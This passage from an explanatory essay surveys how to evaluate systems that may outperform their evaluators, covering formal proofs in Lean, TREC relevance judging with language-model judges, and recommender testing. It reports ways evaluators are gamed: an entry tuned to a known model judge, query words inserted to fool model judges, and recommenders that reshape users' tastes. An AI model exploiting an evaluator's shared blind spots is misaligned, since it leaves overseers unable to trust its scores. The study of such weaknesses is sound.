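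Nobody could prove that version, so a mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect cube" is true because there are no such primes. Similarly, if a definition in a long formal development accidentally describes nothing, a checker will correctly accept a theorem about every object that fits the definition.

For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. Mathlib's statement fits on one line: if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. (Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.) *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement and the theory behind it well before Claude's proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory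 had vetted it. The communities then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.

Other theorems are much harder to state. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has also proved in Lean. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Sometimes the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. This was true for about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

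The same problem would arise in physics. Suppose someone proved in Lean that a mathematical object with certain properties exists, and presented the object as a theory of the strong nuclear force. Lean could confirm that the object has those properties, but only people who know the physics could judge whether they are the properties such a theory should have.

### Answers without short certificates

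Some claims are precise but may still have no short certificate. Suppose a delivery company asks for a round trip of less than 1,000 kilometres through 20 towns. The route is the certificate, since anyone can add up the distances. But a claim that the route is the shortest possible also covers some 60 million billion alternatives, and the route does not show that none of them is shorter. A mathematical argument can sometimes show that a route is the shortest, or close to it. For example, a proof that no route is shorter than 990 kilometres shows that a route of 1,000 kilometres is within about 1 per cent of the best. However, most complexity theorists believe that no method gives short certificates of optimality in every case.

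Even a claim that a solution is nearly optimal can be too hard to check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, approximating the best solution beyond a certain accuracy is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. If such problems always had short certificates showing that a solution was close to the best, the belief behind the previous paragraph would be wrong.

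"This code has no flaw" is a similar claim. An input that crashes the program disproves it, but successful runs prove it only if they cover every possible input. The logician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It is still possible to prove that particular programs are correct, but only relative to a statement of what correct behaviour is.

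For many valuable outputs, no such statement exists. If an adviser recommends closing a factory, the owner may not know for years how it turned out, and will never see what would have happened had the factory stayed open. Strategy and research taste, the ability to choose questions worth pursuing, are hard to judge for the same reason. Even the Riemann hypothesis has this problem, since mathematicians prized it partly because they expected a proof to require new ideas. Williams notes that Alpöge's proof was still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained such ideas. Lean could certify the proof within a day, but it doesn't measure how much a proof will teach people.

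This difference may also affect which abilities AI systems gain first. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, as saying that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". If so, systems will surpass people soonest on *checkable tasks*, those whose results can be confirmed by a much simpler procedure than the one that produced them. Evaluators could then have excellent evidence of how well a system performs these tasks but know little about how good its advice is. Williams raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

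### Is evaluation easier than generation in general?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. He cited NP problems, and also argued that comparing two smartphones is much easier than designing a better one and that reviewing a paper takes far less time than doing the research. If this holds for alignment research too, people could hand much of the work to AI systems and judge the results.

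The everyday cases are weaker evidence than the mathematical ones. A reviewer spends less time on a paper than its authors did, but may not notice that they invented the data. An easy check is useful only if it is accurate enough, and peer review is less accurate than checking a number's proposed factors by multiplying them.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued the opposite in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), on the forum LessWrong. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, for example one that stops at once. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Verifying can be harder because the person generating something can choose a simple instance they understand, while the verifier has to deal with whatever someone else has produced, as many programmers know from reading a stranger's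 code.

Wentworth's everyday example was the portable air conditioner. The common type blows indoor air out of the window through a single hose, and warm air leaks into the house to replace it. He argued that buyers are satisfied because they feel cold air coming out of the machine and don't notice how much cooling they lose. Paul Christiano disputed how large the loss was. They disagreed partly about physics and partly about how often ordinary users miss the flaws that matter, which is not something complexity theory can be used to settle.

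Turing's theorem refutes the principle as a universal law, but it is less damaging to Leike's practical hope, because an evaluator can often refuse work that is hard to check. A company could reject any program that comes without a proof that it stops, just as mathematicians could ask for a proof in Lean. How far this approach helps depends on how much important work can be put in such a form, and nobody yet knows how to do that for advice and strategy.

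Experiments on language models have found that checking an answer can be easier or harder than producing one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that models often matched or beat people at producing answers, but did worse than people at choosing the right answer from several options or answering questions about what they had just written. These models are now long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it shows that a system can produce good work without being equally able to judge it, perhaps because it learned by imitating finished work.

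*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Song, Zhang and colleagues, measured how much a model's answers improve when the model scores them itself and favours the ones it rates highly. The largest models tested improved a good deal on Sudoku but hardly at all on short factual questions. Anyone can check a Sudoku grid against the rules, but a model that doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can't tell from the word "Ouagadougou" that the answer is right, though a much weaker evaluator with an atlas could quickly check it.

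## What happened in search evaluation when systems caught up with the judges?

Search engine results come with no proof that they are relevant to someone's question. A person has to read a document and decide, and another person may decide differently. Researchers have nevertheless compared search engines since the 1960s. For most of that time, any careful reader could judge a document better than the software could, but this is no longer clearly true.

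### Cranfield, TREC and pooling

Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, devised the standard method for evaluating search engines. It needs a fixed collection of documents, a fixed set of search needs, and a *relevance judgment* for every pairing, which records whether the document answers the need. The judgments form an answer key, so a program can score a new search engine in seconds by comparing the engine's results with the key.

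The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly campaign on this pattern, since the early 1990s. Participants receive a set of *topics*, each describing what a searcher wants, and submit a ranked list of documents for each one. Judging every document against every topic, as Cleverdon did, would be impractical at this scale, since half a million documents and 50 topics make 25 million pairs. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the alternative, called *pooling*. The organisers combine the top results from every system (often the first 100) and remove duplicates. The person who wrote the topic then marks each document in this pool as relevant or not. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

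Judging even a pool of documents takes a lot of work. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the eighth TREC pooled more than 86,000 documents from 129 systems. Judging them took over 700 hours, or about half a minute per document, and cost roughly $15,000.

Pooling also makes the evaluator stronger, because an assessor only has to recognise relevant documents that some system has already found. The finished key may therefore contain a set of documents that the assessor would never have found alone and that no single system found in full. Pooling helps less with later systems, because a relevant document that no earlier system ranked highly counts as a mistake when a new one finds it.

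### Judges who disagree

If relevance is partly a matter of opinion, the ranking of search engines might depend on whose judgments are used to score them. Voorhees (1998) tested this on topics from the fourth TREC. Each topic already had judgments from one assessor, and two more assessors independently judged documents from the same pool. NIST used 14 assessors in total.

Relevance assessors disagreed with each other a great deal. The usual measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents both assessors marked relevant divided by the number marked relevant by at least one. If two assessors each mark 70 documents relevant and have 40 in common, the overlap is 40/100, or 0.4. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) gives about 0.4 as the level Voorhees observed.

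She then made alternative keys by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic. With 48 topics there are 3⁴⁸ such keys, so she used a sample. She ranked the systems under each key and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* gives the average as 0.938, which means that only about 3 pairs in 100 changed places.

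The rankings stayed stable because an assessor's peculiarities affect most systems in much the same way. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, and an odd decision on one of 48 topics has little effect. As Faggioli and colleagues note, this holds unless the disagreements have a systematic cause. The assessors were also competent readers with different opinions, so the result does not show that judges who understood less would have produced the same order.

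### An answer key chosen at random

Ian Soboroff, a colleague of Voorhees at NIST, was surprised by her result and wondered how bad the judgments could get before the rankings became unreliable. Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan tested the extreme case in *Ranking Retrieval Systems Without Relevance Judgments* (2001). They ignored the assessors and treated documents drawn at random from the pools of six TRECs as relevant.

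The rankings produced with a random key still resembled the official ones, even though such a key contains no information about the documents' content. Aslam and Savell, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems* (2003), calculated τ for five of the years and got values between 0.39 and 0.52. This means the random key put 70 to 76 per cent of the pairs of systems in the official order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. But it badly misjudged the best systems, giving them scores like those of the worst.

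To explain this, Aslam and Savell measured how alike two systems were by the documents they returned:

similarity = |Ret₁ ∩ Ret₂| / |Ret₁ ∪ Ret₂|,

where Ret₁ and Ret₂ are the two sets of documents. They then ranked every system by its average similarity to the others, again without using any relevance judgments. This ranking agreed closely with the one from the random key, with τ between 0.75 and 0.86. Soboroff's method had been measuring "popularity" instead of "performance".

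The popularity of the documents a system returns is a fair guide to its quality if the system is ordinary. In the eighth TREC, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document but only 3 retrieved each irrelevant one, so a system that returned what the others returned was usually finding relevant documents. The best and worst systems both had little in common with the rest, the worst because they returned irrelevant documents and the best because they found relevant ones that the others missed, so they could not be told apart by popularity.

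Regnault used agreement between thermometers to decide which kind to trust, and anyone who pools the verdicts of several AI judges relies on something similar. Agreement among search engines was informative about easy documents, but this method goes wrong when a system improves on the consensus, because it can do so only by departing from it. Rankings based on agreement still have modest uses. Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*, wanted to use them to give participants in NTCIR, a campaign similar to TREC, a forecast of the results before the human judging began.

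### Soboroff's ceiling

When researchers began to replace human assessors with language models, Soboroff objected that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem. If a model really were a good judge of relevance, he writes, "we would just use it as the system". He argues that a search engine and an assessor both predict which documents a searcher would want. The assessor reads more carefully but is still guessing what would be useful for a hypothetical report. Scoring the engine therefore means comparing two sets of predictions and treating the assessor's as the truth. One could just as well treat the engine's predictions as the truth and score the assessor against them.

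Search evaluation is the strongest case so far for the task version of the claim. Multiplying two factors is a different and much easier job than finding them, but judging one document is a large part of ranking a thousand, so the judge has less of an advantage over the system it judges.

Soboroff states the consequence as a theorem. Let R be the documents that the key lists as relevant to a topic, let A be a system's ranking, and let E(A, R) be its score. If A* is a ranking that puts every document in R ahead of every other document, then for the usual measures

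E(A, R) ≤ E(A*, R) for every ranking A.

No system can outscore the answer key, because the measures are designed to give the highest score to the ranking that follows the key. The important case is when the key is wrong.

Suppose documents A, B, C, D and E are relevant to a topic, but the assessor missed E and mistakenly marked X as relevant. The answer key therefore lists A, B, C, D and X. Each system returns five documents, and its score is the proportion that appear in the key.

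| System | Documents returned | True score | Score under the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | A, B, C, D, E | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Copy of the key | A, B, C, D, X | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Weaker system with its own errors | A, B, C, Y, Z | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weaker system that shares the key's error | A, B, C, X, Y | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The perfect system scores lower than a copy of the key, and the scores alone cannot show that it is better. Soboroff concludes that so-called superhuman performance on benchmarks "is actually just measurement error". He also warns that a key written by a language model will go out of date when a better model appears, because the better model will lose points wherever it corrects the old one's mistakes.

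Matching the system's ability is not enough to make a good evaluator, which must also make different mistakes from the system. A model that judges documents in the same way as it ranks them is as capable as the system it evaluates, because it is that system, but it will give itself a perfect score whatever its true quality.

### What the ceiling does to rankings

A limit on the highest score does not by itself put the systems below it in the wrong order. In the example, a system's score under the key is

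true score + (w − m) / 5,

where w is the number of wrongly listed documents that it returned and m the number of wrongly omitted ones. Two systems change places only if this correction differs between them by more than the gap in their true scores.

Random errors in the key seldom put a worse system above a better one over many topics. Suppose that for each topic the key omits one of the five relevant documents at random and includes an irrelevant one that no system returned. A perfect system then scores 0.8 every time. A system that finds four of the five relevant documents averages 0.64, because each of its four has a four-in-five chance of being in the key. The gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16, so telling them apart takes more topics, but the better system still scores higher on average.

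The order reverses when the weaker system shares the key's mistakes, as happens with the first two systems in the table. This is likely if the same model wrote the key and did the ranking. Soboroff's warning about new models is right in this case, because a new model will score below the old one that wrote the key if the old one is also competing. The new model may still score above every system that does not share the old model's errors.

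### Judges who know something the system does not

Soboroff describes one way past the ceiling. In 2007 Stefan Büttcher and colleagues, including Soboroff, trained a program on TREC's human judgments for a topic and used it to label documents that the assessors had never seen. The program had seen examples of what this particular searcher accepted and rejected, while the systems under test had seen only the topic, so it did not have to be better at searching than they were. Search engines also improve a good deal when a user marks a few results as relevant. Soboroff therefore accepts that a language model could write a useful answer key if it had this *privileged information* and the evaluated systems did not.

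Faggioli and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. People are still needed if they supply the extra information, and if a program can collect it automatically, a search engine presumably could too. The first point is a good reason to keep the assessors, but it doesn't support the claim that the evaluator must be as capable as the system, because people only have to supply some facts about what they want. The second doesn't account for time, since a judge can spend a minute on one document while a search engine has to rank thousands in a fraction of a second. Faggioli and colleagues make this point too, and expect judging models to be larger than ranking models. Soboroff thinks better hardware and smaller models will eventually remove that difference.

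An evaluator can also create privileged information. *GenTREC* (Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to write documents for 300 existing TREC topics, so the researchers knew which topic each document was meant to answer. They added decoys and documents on unrelated subjects, and the full collection of 96,196 documents cost 126 dollars. Nobody had to judge relevance, but when the researchers checked, only 83 per cent of the supposedly relevant documents were relevant.

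They then compared their rankings of search engines with TREC's. The rankings agreed almost perfectly when based on the first 100 results, with τ at 1.0 for one set of TREC topics and 0.95 for another, but differed widely when based on the first 10. The constructed key was good enough to show which engines found a lot of relevant material, but not which engines listed the best of it first.

### People who take the test

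The ceiling is the performance of whoever wrote the answer key, which most people would not match. Soboroff accepts that an exam can show a system outperforming human candidates, because the candidates did not write the answers. In the example, a person who returned A, B, C, Y and Z would score 0.6 and the perfect system 0.8, so the scores would rank them correctly. He objects that search evaluations include no such candidates, since they compare systems only with the key and not with another person's attempt to reproduce it.

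Parry and colleagues took a heavily used test collection from TREC 2019, with 43 topics, and had eight academics from the field judge its documents again, with two judges per topic. Modern collections often give only a short query with no description of what the searcher wants, and this one uses four grades of relevance instead of two. Agreement was even lower than in the 1990s, with an overlap of 0.15 between the old and new grades. But the system rankings produced by the two sets of grades still had a τ of about 0.9, so Voorhees's finding held for modern systems as a group.

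The researchers then treated the new judges as if they were search engines. They ranked the documents by each judge's grades and scored the ranking against the original key using nDCG@10. This measure covers the first ten results, is higher when better documents are nearer the top, and equals 1 for an ideal ranking. The judges scored about 0.81. The leading systems, which used language models to rank documents, scored between 0.78 and 0.80, and the margins of error were too wide to distinguish them from the judges.

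Much of the gap between 0.81 and 1 is due to ambiguity. For the query "dog day afternoon meaning", one assessor may think of the phrase and another of the film. A system that scored 0.95 would probably have learned the original assessors' preferences, and Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems have begun to do this. Systems based on large language models moved the most when the new judgments replaced the old, and the researchers conclude that a test collection can expire.

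A more capable judge would not remove this limit, because even a very skilled judge cannot tell which meaning a searcher had in mind. More information helps. Judges of an ambiguous query agreed more when Parry and colleagues gave them a written account of what the searcher wanted. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports a similar benefit for model judges.

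The systems also still trailed people in how many relevant documents they found. Among documents people had judged, the human rankings placed 86 per cent of the relevant ones in the first hundred, while the best systems placed about 69 per cent there. The collection no longer distinguished systems by the quality of their first ten results, but it could still show which ones missed relevant documents.

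### Language models as relevance judges

The case for model judges began at Microsoft's Bing. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that the search engine had used language models alongside expert labellers since late 2022. Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft tried many prompts and chose one whose labels agreed with feedback from real searchers. They reported that the labels "proved more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". The outside labellers had to guess what searchers wanted, while the model's prompt had been tuned on searchers' own feedback. Trained assessors continued to check the labels regularly.

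Early tests elsewhere were less encouraging. In early 2023 Faggioli and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a thousand documents from the eighth TREC. It agreed with the assessors on 90 per cent of the irrelevant ones but only 47 per cent of the relevant ones. They also had it rejudge the whole pool from a 2021 TREC task, more than 10,000 passages, at about a cent each. Its agreement with the human judgments on individual passages was poor. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26, compared with 0.52 between two sets of human judgments in a comparable study. Even so, the system that ranked first under the human judgments also ranked first under GPT-3.5's.

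Later models also differed from human judges on individual judgments but produced similar rankings of systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large comparison in which model and human judgments ranked systems similarly when results were averaged over all topics, but less similarly on single topics. As in the 1990s, averaging kept the rankings similar despite the individual disagreements.

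Rankings based on a language model's judgments match human-based rankings less closely among the best systems. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, examined five years of a TREC task, with 35 to 100 entries a year, for which GPT-4 had judged extra topics. When entries were scored with nDCG, τ between the human and model rankings was 0.80 to 0.90. A measure of agreement that focuses on the first three or four places, with 1 meaning full agreement, was above 0.9 in two of the years but between 0.54 and 0.69 in the other three. When entries were scored with average precision, an older metric, agreement on those top places never exceeded 0.52. Some entries fell by up to 50 places when GPT-4's judgments replaced the human ones. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites another experiment in which τ dropped to about 0.51 once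 only the 20 best systems were compared, so roughly one pair in four swapped order.

These figures overstate how much the model judges are to blame. The best systems are close together, so any imperfect judge, including a second human assessor, will reverse more pairs among them than across the whole field. In the study by Otero and colleagues, people and GPT-4 also judged different topics, and a system may be better at one set than the other. The study also found that in more than half of the pairs where the human judgments showed no statistically significant difference between the two systems, GPT-4's judgments did. But GPT-4 judged several times as many topics, and a larger sample can detect real differences that a smaller one misses. With equal numbers of topics, the rate fell to between 36 and 72 per cent, depending on the year and the measure, which is still high.

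A fairer test compares the model with individual people. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, asked four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts to judge 812 pairs of queries and legal documents, and had three language models judge the same pairs. The models rated relevance too generously, and their agreement with the human judgments was between κ = 0.32 and 0.53. The researchers then used the judgments to rank 15 search systems. When they scored the systems by nDCG or by a measure based on the position of the first relevant result, the correlation between a model's ranking and the ranking from the four experts' combined judgments was often above τ = 0.9. Sometimes a model's ranking was closer to the combined ranking than a single expert's was, even though the combination included that expert's judgments.

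The models did worse when the score was the proportion of the first ten results that were relevant, or the proportion of all relevant documents that appeared in those ten. These measures depend on a sharp line between relevant and irrelevant, and a generous judge probably draws that line more loosely for some systems than for others.

### When the judge and the system make the same mistakes

Many of the entries in the tests so far did not use language models. Balog and colleagues tested what happens when a language model judges rankings that other language models produced. They took the first 100 results of a simple keyword search for each of 97 queries and had seven rankers based on language models reorder them. For comparison, they used the human judgments to make a "perfect" ranking of the same results, then made five worse ones by swapping some of its best results with some of its worst.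 Four versions of Google's Gemini then judged the documents.

The smallest version's agreement with the human judges was no better than chance, with a κ of about 0. A more capable version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored all seven rankers above the perfect ranking on the 2019 queries. The best of the seven had an nDCG@10 of 0.947 under Gemini's judgments, against 0.864 for the perfect ranking, while under the human judgments the same ranker had 0.747 and the perfect ranking 0.892. Across all 14 rankings, including the original keyword search, τ between Gemini's order and the human order was 0.08, little better than chance. Among the six rankings constructed from human judgments, τ was 0.60, and on the 2020 queries it was 0.87.

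Gemini could therefore tell better rankings from worse ones fairly well as long as none of them came from a language model. It seems to have favoured the choices that language models make about which documents are relevant, as in the second row of the table above. Favouring its own model family cannot fully explain this, since six of the seven rankers used models from outside the Gemini family. Gemini also did not prefer the way language models write, since the score of the perfect ranking hardly changed when the researchers had a model rewrite the documents.

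A competitor can exploit this. According to Balog and colleagues, Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz described an entry to a 2024 TREC task designed around the publicly known model judge. It came 5th under the automatic evaluation and 28th when people judged the results.

The judge models in these experiments are now well behind the best available, but so are the rankers they judged. A newer judge would make fewer mistakes, but any it shared with newer rankers would still raise those rankers' scores.

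The reversal could also mean that language models had become better judges of relevance than TREC's assessors. Balog and colleagues treat the human judgments as the truth, and "perfect" means only that a ranking follows them. If the models were better, the judge and the rankers would agree with each other and differ from the people, and the results would look much the same. Some of the disagreement certainly comes from the models' errors. Marwah Alaofi and colleagues found that inserting words from the query at random places in an irrelevant passage could lead most models they tested to mark it as relevant, which would not fool a careful reader. But that does not show whether the models or the assessors are right about the other passages.

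Asking the assessors to look again would settle some of these cases, but not all. A person who overlooked a document may recognise its value when somebody points it out, but people who review a model's labels also tend to go along with them. Fernandes and colleagues mention an earlier Brazilian collection in which the expert reviewer agreed with every one of the model's scores, which the collection's creators warned might be confirmation bias. For the remaining cases, the evaluator needs evidence that comes from neither the assessors nor the models. Thomas and colleagues had such evidence at Bing, because they could ask the people who had done the searches.

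## What can user behaviour tell us when only the user knows the right answer?

A search assessor has to guess what somebody else wanted to find. Such guesses are even less reliable for recommender systems, which choose films, products or holiday homes to show each person. A film critic can say whether a film is well made, but not whether Maria will want to watch it on Friday night. Two people with the same viewing history may want different films, so even an expert on cinema couldn't write an answer key for them. Only Maria can say for certain what she wants, and evaluators usually have to infer it from what she does.

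### Hiding part of the record

The cheapest method uses choices that people have already made. The evaluator hides some of each person's ratings or purchases, trains the system on the rest, and checks whether it ranks the hidden items highly. If Maria has rated 20 films, the evaluator might train the system on 15 of those ratings and give it credit for recommending any of the other five films that she liked.

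The system gets no credit on this *held-out data* for a film that Maria would have loved but never came across. The gaps in her record are also not random, because she rated films she had chosen to watch from those an earlier system or an advertisement had shown her. A new system that finds better films may therefore lose points, like a search engine that finds a relevant document nobody has judged.

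*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) measured how much this matters for the film site MovieLens. In a second dataset, 51 active users had said how much they wanted to watch films pooled from several recommenders. The study ranked 97 versions of recommendation models by held-out ratings and again by these direct answers. When the aim was to put films that users were very interested in among the top ten, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was at most 0.29, which means that at most about 65 per cent of model pairs were in the same order. The highest τ for any aim was 0.43, and the held-out design that produced it ranked the two best models by the direct answers only 38th and 40th. The mismatch is large, although the sample of users is small.

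### Testing on live users

An *A/B test* avoids the gaps by letting people react to the new system's own recommendations. The company randomly assigns some visitors to the current system, A, and others to the new one, B, and calculates

estimated effect = average outcome under B − average outcome under A,

where the outcome might be 1 if a visitor makes a booking and 0 otherwise. Apart from the system they see, the two groups differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. No visitor has to compare the systems or even know that there are two.

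A model can improve on held-out data without improving results with live users. *JourneyFormer* (2026) describes a model that ranks homes on Airbnb using each guest's past activity. It scored 1.48 per cent better than the previous model on held-out bookings, and in a three-week A/B test it raised the number of guests who booked by 0.55 per cent, a large gain by the company's standards. But a variant that updated its information about each guest in real time instead of once a day gained more than 5 per cent on held-out data and brought no improvement with live guests.

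The engineers' explanation is that the variant kept showing guests homes they had already viewed. Guests often book such a home, so the variant predicted bookings well, but showing the home again did not help anyone decide. Testing on held-out data measures how well a system predicts what guests did, while Airbnb wanted to know what a new ranking would cause them to do. The data also covered only guests who had booked, although the company's main aim was to win over those who had not.

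Airbnb's experience is common. According to *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), most studies that made both comparisons found that the most accurate model offline was not the most successful one live. However, *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) found that better offline results did predict better online performance in simulations, with diminishing returns, though a simulation contains only the behaviour its designers put into it. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) provides stronger evidence from a large live experiment at the retailer OTTO, where some offline measures did track clicks and sales. A company may therefore find a useful offline measure, but it needs live users to find out which one works.

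Live tests can require millions of visitors to detect a small improvement. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors make a booking and a new ranking raises this to 5.025 per cent. The company needs about 12 million visitors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a particular problem for Airbnb, because its users typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before booking.

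### Interleaving two rankings

*Interleaving* needs fewer visitors because each one sees results from both systems in a single merged list. In Airbnb's version, a coin toss decides which system goes first. In each round, the program takes each system's highest-ranked home that is not yet in the merged list. If the two homes differ, it adds both and records which system each came from. If they are the same, it adds the home once and gives neither system credit for it.

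For example, suppose system A ranks five homes in the order a, b, c, d, e and system B ranks five in the order b, c, a, f, g, and that A goes first.

| Round | A's next home | B's next home | Added to the merged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a (credit to A), b (credit to B) |
| 2 | c | c | c (no credit) |
| 3 | d | f | d (credit to A), f (credit to B) |

The guest sees a, b, c, d, f, and if they book f, that counts in favour of B. Over many guests, each system goes first about half the time, so neither benefits from a better position on the page.

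Some guests are much more likely to book than others, which adds noise to an A/B test but affects both systems equally in interleaving, where every guest sees results from both. Zhang and colleagues report that interleaving needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic that A/B testing did. At that ratio, the earlier example would need about half a million visitors instead of 24 million. Airbnb still uses interleaving only to choose candidates for A/B tests, which show what happens when guests see one system's complete ranking.

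### Estimating from past logs

A company may also want to know how a new system would do before showing it to anyone. It can estimate this if the old system chose items partly at random and the company knows how likely each choice was. The standard method is *inverse propensity weighting*:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Here n is the number of past displays, aᵢ is the item shown to visitor xᵢ, and rᵢ is the reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The old system had probability π₀ of showing that item to that visitor, and the new one would have probability π. If the new system would show an item twice as often as the old one did, each click on it counts twice.

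Suppose the old system showed item B in 200 of 1,000 past displays, a rate of 20 per cent, and B drew 30 clicks. The new system would always show B. Each click on B therefore has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and clicks on other items have a weight of 0 because the new system would never show them. The new system's estimated click rate is 30 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.15, or 15 per cent.

Dividing 30 by 200 gives the same answer, because the old system showed B to everyone at the same rate. The weights matter when the rates differ. Suppose half the visitors were sports fans, and the old system showed B to 30 per cent of the fans and 10 per cent of the others. If 27 of the 150 fans who saw B clicked, and 3 of the 50 others, there are still 200 displays and 30 clicks, but the weighted estimate is (27/0.3 + 3/0.1) / 1,000 = 12 per cent. Simple division gives 15 per cent, which is too high because the old system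 showed B mostly to the people who were more likely to click.

The method becomes unreliable when the old system seldom showed what the new one would. If the old system had shown B only 1 per cent of the time, a single extra click would raise the estimate by ten percentage points, and if it had never shown B, the log would contain no information about it. This is a serious problem for ranked lists, because the old system may never have shown most of the possible orders. Still, the method has worked in practice. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) describes how engineers used estimates from logs to choose a query-rewriting model, which then beat the existing one in a two-week A/B test.

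Log-based estimates have one surprising advantage. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that an A/B test, usually considered the gold standard, can pick the wrong system more often than an offline estimate does. The uncertainty in a comparison of two estimates is

Var(Â − B̂) = Var(Â) + Var(B̂) − 2 Cov(Â, B̂).

In an A/B test, the two estimates come from different people, so their errors are unrelated and the last term is zero. Two estimates from the same log share many of their errors, which partly cancel when we subtract one estimate from the other. The comparison can therefore be more accurate than an A/B test's, even though each estimate may be less accurate.

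### Authority without expertise

None of the guests in these tests could do the system's job of ranking thousands of homes for strangers, and most could not explain how the ranking works. They can still evaluate the system because it is trying to predict their own preferences, and they have the *authority* to say what those are. This differs from the cases in which a weak evaluator checks a strong system's proof or factorisation, which is correct or incorrect whether or not anyone checks it.

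The task version of the claim is therefore false for questions of preference, however capable recommenders become. A system far more intelligent than Maria would still depend on her to find out whether she enjoyed the film.

Such a system might predict Maria's reactions better than she can, since people often misjudge what they will enjoy. An evaluator could only establish this by comparing the predictions with how Maria actually reacted, which gives her reactions an authority that her own forecasts lack.

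A harder problem is that a system can change what people want. Suppose a year of recommendations gives Maria a taste for angry political videos, and she now gives a high rating to a system she would have rejected at the start. She is the authority on both her old and new preferences, but the evaluator can't tell from either which one the system ought to serve.

### What users cannot vouch for

Even when users have this authority, their behaviour may not show clearly what they want. Airbnb's engineers also tried training their model to predict which homes guests would view as well as which they would book. This again improved the held-out score but not the live results, perhaps because guests open many listings only to compare them. Parajuli and colleagues' second dataset came from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. One of their thresholds counts a video as relevant if someone watched at least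 85 per cent of it, but people also finish videos they regret watching.

Some harms appear too slowly for a test to catch. A video recommender could raise viewing time in a three-week trial and leave its users short of sleep for years. Parajuli and colleagues note that even an ideal offline evaluation may not capture long-term satisfaction. Other harms are invisible to the user. A guest who books an expensive flat may never learn that the system left out a cheaper and better one. The test also leaves out the neighbours who put up with the guest's noise.

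Users' preferences also can't settle matters of fact. Huyen (2025), in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, considers chatbots that show people two answers and ask which they prefer. This works for songs, since anyone can say which of two they like more. But if someone asks whether phone radiation is linked to brain tumours, their vote between "yes" and "no" shows only which answer they find more convincing. Huyen points out that people usually ask a maths question because they don't know the answer, so they can't judge which of two answers is right.

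Many products raise both kinds of question. An Airbnb guest can say whether the flat was pleasant but probably not whether the wiring was safe. An evaluator can ask the guest about the stay and send an electrician to check the wiring, but would be wrong to treat the guest's five-star rating as evidence about the wiring.

### Simulated users

Real users are slow and expensive, and their behaviour varies from one session to the next. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, argue that none of the usual methods can compare interactive systems in repeatable experiments. A fixed test collection cannot respond to what the system does. People in a study learn from the first session and act differently in the second. An A/B test exposes customers to a system that may be bad.

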